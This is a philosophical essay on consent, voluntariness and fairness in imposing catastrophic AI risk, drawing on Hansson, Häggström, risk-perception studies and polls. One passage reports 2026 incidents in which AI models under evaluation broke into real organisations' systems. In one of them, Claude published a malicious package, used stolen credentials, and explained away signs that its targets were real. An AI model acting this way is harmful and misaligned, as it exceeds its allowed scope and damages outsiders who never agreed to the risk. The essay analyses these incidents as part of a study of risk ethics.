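# Consent, voluntariness and fairness in the ethics of imposing catastrophic AI risk

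## What does it mean to impose a risk, and does AI development do it?

The ethics of risk imposition is the study of when one person may expose another to a chance of harm. To impose a risk is to act, or adopt a policy, in a way that gives other people a chance of harm they would not otherwise face. The usual examples are traffic, industrial chemicals and nuclear power. Artificial intelligence is now among them because a number of researchers and company heads believe that advanced systems pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

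*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) illustrates the problem with a taxi driver who has three members of one family in the back and is approaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver asks the passengers whether to try to jump it. Success would save five minutes, but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passengers sensibly say no. The paper then turns to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. The same choice recurs with each stronger model.

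The two decisions differ in three ways. The passengers know the odds, while nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. The taxi decision puts four lives and five minutes at stake, while the AI decision puts at stake eight billion lives and whatever good a widely used AI might do. And the driver asks first, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives may be at stake. Häggström thinks all three differences call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. The objection about asking doesn't depend on how the harms compare with the benefits, but the one about stakes does, because the benefits grow along with the danger. Häggström holds that in both cases the bad outcome is many orders of magnitude worse than the good outcome is good.

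### Risk, uncertainty and expected value

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes five meanings of "risk". In his own theory, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair exchange of risks. The first meaning is an unwanted event that may or may not happen, such as lung cancer for a smoker. The second is the cause of such an event, such as smoking. The third is the event's probability, as when someone puts the risk that smoking will shorten a life at 50%. The fourth, which professional risk analysts usually intend, is the event's probability multiplied by a measure of how bad it is. The fifth comes from decision theory, where a decision is made "under risk" when the person deciding knows the probabilities.

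The analysts' sense is a case of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Jumping the bridge has an expected cost of 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 deaths. Häggström runs the same sum for a hypothetical AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone:

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths.

That is 200,000 times the figure for the taxi, yet each person on Earth would face a chance of death 10,000 times smaller than each passenger does. One of the main disagreements among moral theories of risk is whether the total or each person's individual risk matters more. Häggström does not treat the 8,000 as decisive. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss is the form of reasoning in Pascal's Wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward is worth staking one's life on. Decision theorists still disagree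 about when such reasoning can be trusted.

A decision is made under uncertainty, as opposed to risk, when the probabilities are unknown or known only roughly. Hansson thinks nearly every real decision is of this kind, with dice and coins as the textbook exceptions. An expert's probability estimate does not remove the uncertainty for everyone else. Experts have been wrong before, and for a layperson the possibility that they are wrong again may be the larger part of the danger. Hansson gives the example of a man who has checked a revolver and says he knows it is empty. If somebody then points it at his head and asks whether to pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no. His evidence is the same as before, but a mistake could now kill him. A member of the public who hears from a developer that its new model is probably safe is in much the same position.

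### Consent, voluntariness and fairness

We can know how probable and severe a harm is without knowing whether anyone asked the people exposed, whether they could have avoided the risk, or who profits from it. These are separate questions, although people tend to conflate them in everyday complaints about a risk.

Consent is permission, and informed consent is permission given freely by someone who understands the risk and can refuse it. Suppose a patient with a fatal disease joins a drug trial in a poor country. She understands the dangers and nobody pressures her, so her consent is real. But the arrangement is not voluntary in the sense used here, because refusing would mean near-certain death, which leaves her no reasonable way to avoid the risk. It is also unfair, because if the drug works, the maker will sell it only in rich countries.

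A voluntary risk is one that a person knowingly takes and could avoid at reasonable cost. Someone who reads a sign warning of stray golf balls, and still chooses the public footpath beside the course over an equally pleasant path nearby, takes that risk voluntarily. But she has not given the club permission to hit balls over her head, and only the golfers benefit from the game.

Fairness concerns who bears the risk and who gains from it. Ambulances that run red lights put everyone on the street in some danger. The practice is fair if everyone is about equally likely to be hit and about equally likely to need an ambulance one day, even though the town never asked residents individually and they could avoid the danger only by staying indoors.

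The risk in Häggström's taxi example is consensual, voluntary and fairly shared. The driver asks the passengers, who would lose only five minutes by declining, and everyone in the car, including the driver, shares both the gain and the danger. By contrast, individuals do not give permission for the release of a dangerous AI model, and Häggström suggests democratic approval as a substitute. Nor can they opt out of the risk, since a person who has never used a chatbot would die in an AI catastrophe along with the subscribers. Fairness is harder to judge. The owners of a successful AI company stand to gain far more than a farmer who never uses its products, but the farmer might also benefit from new medicines or cheaper goods, and the owners would die in an extinction too.

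### The Trinity test

The first nuclear test is a well-known precedent for a few people deciding whether to run a risk on behalf of everyone. The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, carried it out in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had asked his colleagues whether the heat of such a bomb might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and release enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. In an interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, recalled working through the problem and finding ignition "just incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski and others later made fuller calculations that supported his conclusion.

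Häggström concludes that those in charge of the test did not know the atmosphere was safe, because the last sentence of Konopinski's report calls further work on the subject "highly desirable". He sees the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI judged the model probably not yet able to replicate and gather resources on its own, but added that more research was needed. However, Konopinski's report is dated 1946, the year after the explosion, so it is weak evidence of what anyone believed on the morning of the test. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain the atmosphere was safe, and that his only worry was that the bomb would fizzle.

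A later story, if true, suggests that not everyone involved was so calm. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Arthur Compton, Oppenheimer's superior in 1942. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), Compton said he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Neither number has any visible basis in the physics. Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood Compton and, when Kent enquired through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up. Kent, a Cambridge physicist, thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, since he never corrected her account in print.

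If so, one official had decided how much risk to the whole world was acceptable. With somewhat over two billion people alive in 1945, three in a million comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent was writing about a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, where physicists had offered the public an upper bound of two in a hundred million on the chance of destroying the Earth, and had called it safe. He calculates that this bound still allows 120 expected deaths. He argues that scientists chosen by the people running an experiment should not decide for themselves what chance of catastrophe the public ought to accept.

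Physicists now know that the atomic bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere. Whether they imposed a risk by testing it depends on what we mean by probability. Hansson notes that a probability can describe how the world is, as a frequency or a propensity, or how strongly someone believes something. The chance of ignition was zero in the first sense, so the physicists could have imposed a risk only in the second, relative to what they knew when they went ahead. The same may be true of an AI model, because training might already have settled whether it is disposed to turn on people, even though no one can tell. A moral objection to releasing that model has to be an objection to acting in ignorance, and it can be sound even if the model later proves harmless.

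Fallout was a hazard in both senses. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) reports that the organisers scheduled the explosion for four in the morning, when most people nearby would be asleep. They wrote two press releases in advance, one attributing the blast to an exploding ammunition dump and the other adding gas shells to the story, to explain an evacuation if radiation made one necessary. 144 soldiers stood by with 140 vehicles. When rain threatened to bring the radioactive dust down in concentrated patches, the organisers waited until half past five, even though this meant more witnesses. They would not wait longer, because President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted him to know whether the weapon worked.

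So the organisers gave some weight to the residents' safety, but they never gave the residents a choice. Because of the prepared lie, even people in the path of the dust would not learn what they had been exposed to.

### The case for concern in late 2026

Häggström's version of the argument that AI could do something comparable has three steps. First, machines far better than humans at the thinking needed to take control of the world are possible. Second, developers may build them before long. Third, unless someone makes sure that such a machine's goals fit human values, it may acquire quite different goals and put them first. The third step rests partly on the theoretical claims that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal and that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. It also rests on experiments in which current models misbehave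 despite their developers' efforts.

In 2026 some of that misbehaviour affected outsiders. On July 21 OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation, and called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI had not known about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic, a rival developer, then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says that versions of its model Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations. They had been set to find a hidden piece of data in what they were told was a simulation, but they had access to the internet.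 In one run Claude published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

These are small cases of risk imposition, and the harm was slight, but the organisations had not agreed to take part in the tests, could hardly avoid a danger they did not know about, and gained nothing from it. The developers did not mean to expose them, so the fault is closer to a driver's carelessness than to a gamble like Compton's. Both companies were testing their models at the time. Häggström points out that a developer must run a model to test it, so the exposure starts before any decision to release.

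In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security firm Sophos, McKerchar reads the incidents as containment failures of a kind that ordinary security practice has dealt with for decades. Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own cases, calling them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the fit between a system's conduct and what its makers intend). By September, after re-running parts of the record with altered evidence, it had concluded instead that the models had explained away signs that their targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. It also found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. These findings bear on catastrophic risk because they support worry about how well developers understand their models and about testing, which had given no warning of misconduct this serious, but they are not evidence that any of these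 models wanted to take over anything.

Some sceptics also object that present systems lack real intelligence, or that software without robots cannot do much physical damage. Häggström replies that the first argument would usually imply that humans lack real intelligence too, and that an AI with internet access could persuade or hire people to act for it. He grants that reasonable people disagree about how soon AI might become superintelligent, meaning far better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks.

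The numbers differ accordingly, and they do not all measure the same thing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 10 to 25% in 2023, and Häggström's own figure is well into double digits. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Its own study polled 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025. The panel put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years at 21.5% if organisations and governments carried on as usual. Harm could count as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, but also if it caused more than $100 billion in losses, which a single bad hurricane can do. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries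 of belief, not measured frequencies. The same panel judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to these risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for addressing them.

None of this settles how likely a catastrophe is, but we can ask the moral question without knowing. If the chance is more than negligible, may developers impose it on people who have not agreed to it? The question excludes negligible chances because every act carries some remote chance of disaster. A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war, but nobody concludes that drivers need everyone's consent to turn a corner. Häggström would not object to an AI model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation.

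People disagree about how small a risk must be to count as negligible. Kent calculates that consistency with established policy on radiation hazards would require a chance of global catastrophe no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even on assumptions generous to risk-takers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, given the other dangers that AI might avert. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model, because at a 2% risk per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. All the estimates of extinction or existential catastrophe given above exceed Aaronson's limit, which is about twenty trillion times Kent's annual limit.

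## Do people judge risks by whether they are voluntary and fairly shared?

Kent's and Aaronson's limits on catastrophic risk don't depend on whether anyone agreed to the risk. Researchers have tried since the late 1960s to find out whether ordinary people think consent matters. Much of the early work grew out of the dispute over nuclear power, which worried the public far more than it worried engineers. According to a famous estimate from that period, people accept voluntary risks a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. The number is unreliable, and later studies have had trouble separating voluntariness from the other things that make a risk frightening.

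### Starr's factor of a thousand

The estimate comes from *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), by the American engineer Chauncey Starr. Starr assumed that a society finds an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and harms by trial and error. If so, accident statistics show how much danger people will put up with in return for a given benefit. Economists call this a revealed preference because it is inferred from what people have done rather than what they say they want.

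Starr plotted several activities on a graph, with the benefit per person on one axis and the risk of death on the other. For voluntary activities such as skiing, he measured the benefit by what participants spent. For involuntary ones, he estimated how much the activity added to people's income. He then drew one line through the voluntary activities and another through the involuntary ones. On both lines, the risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would apparently accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. At the same benefit, the risk on the voluntary line was about a thousand times higher.

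Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted the lines to the same data. The involuntary line had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had not assigned any benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen dropped it, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit on the involuntary line, compared with a power of 1.8 on the voluntary line. Lines with such different slopes have to cross. Until they do, each doubling of the benefit shrinks the ratio between the two risks by a factor of about 18, so no single ratio describes the difference.

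The other points are not very reliable either. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen note that the utilities' output would be just as reasonable a measure, and it gives about $100. By Starr's cubic rule, a benefit ten times smaller justifies a risk a thousand times smaller. So if electric power started on his involuntary line, this change alone would move it to the voluntary line.

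Otway and Cohen thought that people care about control and about being able to avoid a danger, but doubted that data like these could measure how much. Starr had been fairly cautious, calling his ratio one of several "interesting points", though people who cited him often left out his qualifications.

Involuntary risks are also a poor guide to people's preferences. The operator and the regulator decide how safe a power station is, and someone who lives nearby may put up with the result because moving house is expensive. Starr even applied his method to the Vietnam War, and estimated that its risk, as seen by society as a whole, was close to the average risk of death from disease. A conscript would be unlikely to accept that average as a measure of what the country was asking of him, because he had not chosen to go and most people did not have to.

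### Rating thirty activities

A more direct method is to ask people, as the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues did in 1978. They questioned members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, on 30 activities and technologies ranging from swimming to nuclear power. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in August 2013.

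Some participants estimated how much each activity benefits society, while others estimated the risk of dying from it. Each group gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion. Everyone then said whether the present risk of each activity was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. Finally, they rated all 30 activities on nine seven-point scales. The first measured whether people take on the risk voluntarily. Others covered whether skill or diligence could prevent a death, whether the risk was new, whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people felt a gut-level dread of it.

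In the 1978 data, voluntariness had a correlation of only 0.08 with how deadly people thought an activity was, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for dread was 0.64. This weakens Starr's claim less than it seems to, because his claim was about which risks people accept, and someone can think a risk is small and still object to it.

The question about changing the risk is therefore more useful. The researchers calculated an acceptable level of risk by dividing an activity's perceived risk by the factor by which people wanted it reduced. For example, motor vehicles had a perceived risk of 50 in 2013, and participants wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, which gives an acceptable level of about 6.3. Among participants who had estimated risks, the acceptable level averaged about 26 for the ten activities rated most voluntary and about 19 for the ten rated most involuntary.

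That is the direction Starr would predict, but the gap is small and there are large exceptions. Skiing had the most voluntary rating, yet these participants wanted it to be 12 times safer. Pesticides had the second most involuntary rating, yet they thought pesticides could be somewhat riskier than they are. The scale could not have shown a factor close to a thousand, because the average perceived risks ranged only from 17 to 77. The group also had only 33 people, so the figure for any single activity is unreliable. Even so, Starr's ratio, taken literally, implies a much clearer pattern.

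The early studies are better known for a different result, which came from factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind ratings that rise and fall together. In later versions, which Slovic summarised in 1987, one dimension was "dread risk", which covered risks that people find uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and frightening, along with risks whose benefits go to people other than those in danger. The other was "unknown risk", which covered risks that are new, delayed, hard to observe or poorly understood.

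Studies have differed on whether voluntariness belongs with unknown risk or with dread. In 1978 it was tied almost only to unknown risk, with a loading (a measure of how closely a characteristic follows a dimension) of 0.89 on that dimension and 0.03 on dread. By 1985 Slovic and his colleagues were associating involuntary risks with dread. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, voluntariness loads about equally on both, at 0.64 on unknown risk and 0.65 on dread. Together the two dimensions account for 84% of the variation in the 2013 ratings, but neither isolates voluntariness, so a hazard could score high on either because of other characteristics.

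None of the nine scales covered whether people had given permission for a risk or who profited from it. The voluntariness scale is not a good measure of permission. Surgeons normally need a patient's consent to operate, but participants in 2013 rated surgery 3.99 on a scale where 1 is voluntary and 7 is involuntary, which tied it with food preservatives as the fourth most involuntary of the 30 items. They were presumably thinking of patients who have no real alternative, like the dying woman in the drug trial described earlier. Participants rated motor vehicles and commercial aviation at about 3, on the voluntary side of the midpoint, although Starr had used both to draw his involuntary line.

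### Involuntary risks differ in other ways

X-rays and nuclear power are useful to compare because both expose people to radiation. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, observe that diagnostic X-rays carry similar risks to nuclear power, but that people do not dread them in the same way and often underestimate the danger. The gap remained in 2013, when perceived risk was 64 for nuclear power and 20 for X-rays. Consent and fairness might explain it. A patient usually agrees to an X-ray and is the one who benefits, while people living around a reactor may never have agreed to it and may benefit no more than anyone else on the grid.

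Unlike an X-ray machine, a nuclear power plant can contaminate a city. On a scale from 1 (risks that kill one person at a time) to 7 (risks that kill many at once), X-rays scored 2.01 and nuclear power 5.97. Slovic and colleagues suspected that people were thinking of nuclear weapons. Because the two technologies differ in so many ways, the comparison can't show which difference people are responding to.

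The same problem affects the whole list. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, people thought they had less control over more involuntary risks, with a correlation of −0.80. Involuntary risks also tended to be rated as more dreaded and more catastrophic, but these correlations were only 0.39 and did not meet the researchers' strict test of significance. Dread was much more strongly linked to control than to voluntariness. So part of what looks like an objection to involuntary risks could be an objection to risks that people cannot control once exposed.

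Fox-Glassman and Weber used a regression to estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Each one-point step towards "involuntary" went with a rise of 10.2 points in perceived risk. This is weak evidence that voluntariness matters in its own right, because in the same regression each one-point step towards *more* controllable went with a rise of 14.7 points, the opposite of what we would expect from the theory of dread. The researchers were estimating nine effects from 30 activities, and several of the nine measured nearly the same thing, so it is hard to justify trusting the first coefficient while explaining away the second. Even if the estimates were reliable, we could learn little from them about which risks people are prepared to accept, because the regression concerns how deadly people think an activity is.

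People might also object to involuntary risks because they think those risks are large. Many of the opponents of nuclear power whom Slovic and colleagues studied expected a serious accident within their lifetime and thought it could kill hundreds of thousands or even millions of people. Anyone who believes this can oppose nuclear power because of the expected number of deaths, whether or not they care about consent. People can also badly misjudge the size of a risk. In an earlier study by Slovic and colleagues, participants thought accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, when disease killed about 15 times as many.

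Slovic and colleagues nevertheless list voluntariness and the fair distribution of benefits among the things that affect people's attitudes and that tables of death rates leave out. That seems likely. But a survey of existing technologies is a poor way to find out how much each factor contributes, because few hazards differ in only one respect.

### Experiments on who bears the risk

In an experiment, by contrast, researchers can invent hazards that have the same expected number of deaths and differ only in how the risk is distributed among people.

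A preference for sharing risk equally can conflict with a wish to avoid the worst outcome. Suppose that one policy will certainly kill the first of two people and spare the second, while another gives each an independent 50% chance of dying. Both policies have an expected toll of one death. The second policy shares the danger equally, but it has a 25% chance of killing both people. The operations researcher Ralph Keeney argued around 1980 that this conflict is quite general.

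*Equity and Public Risk* (1982) reports a test of whether people care more about spreading risk evenly or about avoiding catastrophes. Participants chose between the certain death of one person in a population, with nobody knowing in advance who it would be, and a small independent risk for each person that adds up to one expected death. In a town of 1,000, the second option would give everybody a one-in-a-thousand risk, with about a 37% chance that nobody died and a 26% chance that two or more people did. On Keeney's argument, those who want risk spread evenly should choose the independent risks, and those who are averse to catastrophes should choose the certain death. The majority showed aversion to catastrophes.

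This result is better evidence that people dislike the possibility of several deaths at once than that they are indifferent to fairness. If every resident is equally likely to be the unknown victim, each faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of death under both options, so someone who cares about equal chances has no reason to prefer either. We can't infer from it what people would say if the town put the whole risk on one poor neighbourhood.

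Keller and Sarin (1995), in *Fair processes for societal decisions involving distributional inequalities*, used a task closer to such disputes. Participants chose among many possible sites for a hazardous facility, each of which divided the risks and benefits differently between two communities. Keller and Sarin compared several ways of making the decision to see how the process affected the choice of site and each community's share. Varying the process is important because residents who get an equal share of the risk may still object that nobody consulted them.

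The distinction between aversion to unequal risk and aversion to catastrophe matters for AI because extinction would spread the danger about as evenly as possible while killing everyone at once. People averse to catastrophe would consider it the worst possible risk, even though those who mind only unequal exposure would have little to complain about. A fairness objection would have to concern something else, such as who profits or who decides.

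### What people think about AI

Pollsters have mostly asked whether people worry about AI and what they want governments to do. In June 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 American adults whether they agreed with a public statement that many AI researchers and company heads had signed. The statement called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. After adjusting the sample to match the population, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed.

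The poll's respondents also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%, and an estimated 13% of the population would have said zero. A person who believed in a 15% chance of extinction would want governments to make reducing that risk a priority whether or not they cared about consent. So agreement with the statement isn't evidence that the public objects to how AI companies are imposing the risk.

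People also probably did not hold such beliefs very firmly. In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities had offered verbal options instead of a percentage, and it estimated that 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". In the June poll, an estimated 68% worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. Slovic and colleagues describe an even larger effect of wording in judgments about influenza. When researchers asked how many people die out of every 100,000 who catch it, the average answer was 393. When they said that 80 million people catch it in a normal year and asked how many die, the answers worked out to 6 in 100,000.

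For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. They want more public pressure for AI regulation, and were looking for the messages most likely to produce it. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity, but they ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment. Women and people on lower incomes were more concerned than average about AI's negative effects, and wealthier respondents were more optimistic.

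We would expect the income gap if people judged AI by who gains from it, but also if each person considered only whether AI would be good for them. To tell these explanations apart, a pollster would need to ask richer respondents whether they would object to an arrangement in which they did well and poorer people carried the risk.

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages about different dangers on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. This is a little surprising, because an AI catastrophe has nearly every feature that older research found people dread in nuclear power. Trippenbach and colleagues think that reminders of death put people off, and that an AI takeover is too far from anything in their experience. They contrast it with nuclear war, which people could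 picture because they had seen photographs of Hiroshima. That would fit Slovic and colleagues' finding that people judge a danger partly by how easily they can imagine it. If so, opinion may have shifted since AI agents broke into real companies' systems in 2026, which happened after both of these surveys.

The 30 activities in the older studies are not a very good guide to AI. The participants in 2013 thought science understood all of them fairly well. Even the least understood, food colouring, was rated 3.23 on a scale where 7 means the risk is not known at all. But experts' estimates of the danger from AI differ widely. An AI catastrophe would also be involuntary, uncontrollable, new and fatal on an enormous scale, so a survey that simply added AI to the list would have the old problem in an extreme form.

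To find out whether consent and fairness affect people's judgments of AI, a researcher would have to vary them while keeping the size of the risk fixed. Participants might read about a company's planned AI system with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe and a stated set of benefits. Half would read that the company alone had decided to go ahead, and half that voters had approved the system in a referendum. Within each half, some would read that most of the profits go to the company's shareholders, and the rest that everyone gets an equal share. Each participant would see only one of the four versions and say whether going ahead was acceptable.

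The researcher would also have to ask participants how likely they thought the catastrophe was. People who read that a company decided alone may suspect it of playing down the danger, and might reject the project because they think the risk is higher. The experiment would then still fail to separate the effect of consent from the effect of perceived risk. A difference between the versions would be good evidence that consent matters in itself only if it remained among participants who believed the odds were the same.

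The researcher could also give other groups odds of one in a thousand or one in a million, to see how much more risk people accept once voters have approved it. Starr tried to measure the same thing for voluntary risks. Testing the effect of voluntariness would require a smaller hazard, such as an AI system that runs the traffic lights in one district, because no one can avoid a global catastrophe by moving away.

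## What does Sven Ove Hansson's account require before someone may be exposed to risk?

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only what people think about consent and fairness, not whether they are right, though Hansson thinks they often are. When experts and the public disagree about a risk, Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, blames the experts' method for leaving out voluntariness, consent and justice, whereas commentators usually blame poor communication. In his account, each of us has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and anyone who wants to expose us to it has to show that the case is an exception.

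### Theories made for known outcomes

Hansson complains that moral philosophers have mostly written about acts whose results are known in advance. They have left uncertainty to decision theorists, who take the value of each outcome as given and combine it with the probabilities to work out what to do. He doubts that this can capture everything that matters. In his entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares throwing a brick at someone from a high building with throwing one off without looking below. Both acts are wrong, but in different ways, and the difference isn't just in how likely the brick is to hit someone.

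Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences for everyone. One way to apply this to risk is to judge an act by its actual outcome. Hansson imagines an engineer who doesn't reinforce a bridge before a heavy transport crosses it, although there is a 50% chance that the bridge will collapse. If the bridge holds, on this view she did the right thing. That is hard to believe, and the view can't help anyone who has to decide before the outcome is known.

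The usual alternative is expected value, which Hansson accepts for large numbers of similar events. If 400 people a year would die on the roads without compulsory seat belts and 300 with them, a government that requires them can be fairly sure of saving about 100 lives a year, because chance variations largely cancel out. They don't cancel out in a single choice between a 0.1% chance of killing 50 people and a 10% chance of killing one. The first option has half the expected deaths (0.05 against 0.1), but we can't know that it will turn out better. We could still follow expected value as a policy across many such choices, but Hansson points out that even this fails for a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life, because no series of other decisions is long enough to even out so large a loss. Human extinction through AI would be another example.

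He also thinks deciding by expected value can be unfair to individuals. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and the only available repairman would have a 90% chance of dying if sent to fix it. Venting the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman has the lower expected death toll, 0.9 against 10, but Hansson thinks a rational person might refuse to do it. This example is difficult for him because, if the neighbours' risks are independent, venting the gas is almost certain to kill someone and will probably kill about ten. He makes the point better in the encyclopedia entry, where the choice is between a 90% risk for one person and a 1% risk for each of a hundred. The expected tolls there are 0.9 and 1, and it is easier to believe that spreading the risk is worth an extra 0.1 expected deaths.

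Theories based on rights have the opposite problem. A woman's right not to be killed by a motorist might seem to forbid him from doing anything that could kill her, including driving through her town. The obvious remedy is to say that the right doesn't apply when the probability is low enough. The philosopher Robert Nozick saw that believers in strict rights can't easily say this, because they think that stealing even a pin violates someone's rights. If they set no minimum size for a harm, it is hard to see how they could justify a minimum probability. An encyclopedia article, *Risk Ethics*, adds that it would be implausible to set such a limit without considering the benefits.

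Under a contract theory, a practice is acceptable if everyone involved agrees to it, or would agree under ideal conditions. If actual agreement is required, any resident can veto every car and any motorist can veto the residents' coal fires, so they block each other. Hansson doesn't think it helps much to ask what people would agree to, because they might follow different rules for dealing with risk. Nobody has shown that cautious and bold people would reach the same agreement.

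Hansson concludes that all these approaches mistakenly try to derive the morality of a risk from its possible outcomes and their probabilities alone, when it also matters who exposes whom, with what intention and for whose benefit. He compares this to the difference between the noun "risk" and the verb "to risk". Defenders of nuclear power talk about how small *the risk* is, while opponents object to the act of *risking* a disaster.

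### The right and its exceptions

Hansson starts from each person's prima facie right not to have others put their health or property at risk. This right holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it. He calls the task of finding such reasons the exemption problem, and he tries out a series of rules to solve it.

Hansson starts with the rule that risk analysts use, which allows a risk if the total benefits exceed the total risks. Suppose a factory brings consumers across the country $10 million a year in benefits and does $1 million of damage to the health of people living around it, who don't use its product. The rule allows the factory, and would still allow it if all the damage fell on one street. Hansson rejects the rule because we don't accept this reasoning elsewhere. A man may not wreck his neighbour's car on the grounds that a third person would gain more than the neighbour lost.

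At the other extreme, we could require that each person gain more from a risk than she loses. This rule would forbid the factory, but it would also forbid road traffic. A woman in Stockholm gets nothing from most of the journeys that strangers make along her street, though any of them could kill her. But she also drives, and exposes the strangers to the same danger. If everyone is better off with cars than without them, she can accept their driving in exchange for her own.

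This covers only exchanges of the same kind of risk. Hansson also wants to allow exchanges of different risks, because a modern economy depends on them. The factory's neighbours might use goods from a second factory in another town, where some residents use goods from the first. Someone who never drives might heat his house with a smoky wood stove. So Hansson looks at whether the whole social system of risk-taking leaves each person better off.

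An arrangement can benefit everyone and still be unfair. For example, one class might do all the dangerous work and be only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while another class lives in comfort and safety. Under the final version of Hansson's rule, we may therefore expose someone to a risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits her.

Under this rule, neighbours who get nothing from the first factory have no complaint if they get a fair return from the rest of the system. If they don't, the owners wrong them no matter how much everyone else gains. The owners must also show that it is acceptable to expose Ms Smith, as Hansson calls the individual bearing the risk, and not just that the risk is worth running. Since a stronger reason overrides her right without cancelling it, they may still owe her something afterwards.

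Hansson revised the rule in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), and *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications* (Rogers, Entwistle and Carter, 2019) quotes the new version. It allows people to expose someone to a risk as part of a social practice that is "persistently justice-seeking" and leaves her better off, provided that she shows she accepts the practice by using the benefits it brings. She must also have as much influence over her exposure as everyone in her position could have without losing the benefits that justify the risk. This last condition rules out a benevolent dictator who shares risks fairly without asking anyone. Hansson does not go as far as requiring informed consent from each individual, since that would bring back the deadlock over cars and coal fires.

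### Judging a choice from its possible futures

Hansson also proposes a method for making decisions under uncertainty, which he calls hypothetical retrospection. The decision-maker imagines that one possible future has come about, looks back from it, and asks whether the decision was morally acceptable. She repeats this for other futures and chooses an option that she could defend in all of them.

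In hypothetical retrospection, people judge a decision by what they knew and the moral values they held when they made it. This is different from trying to avoid regret, because someone who turns down a risky investment may regret it when the company booms and still think he decided correctly. People can also appeal to futures that didn't happen. Hansson gives the example of a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building that never catches fire. The alarm was still a good decision, because there might have been a fire. If the building does catch fire, the owner may wish he had bought a much more expensive sprinkler system, but he can fairly say that a fire was unlikely and that the sprinklers would have made other investments impossible.

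Nobody can examine every future, so Hansson recommends looking, for each option, for the future in which it would be hardest to defend. Sometimes every option is unacceptable in at least one future. We should then choose the one that is least unacceptable at its worst. If f(a, v) measures how seriously option a violates moral requirements when seen from viewpoint v, this means choosing the option with the lowest value of

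max f(a, v), taken over all viewpoints v.

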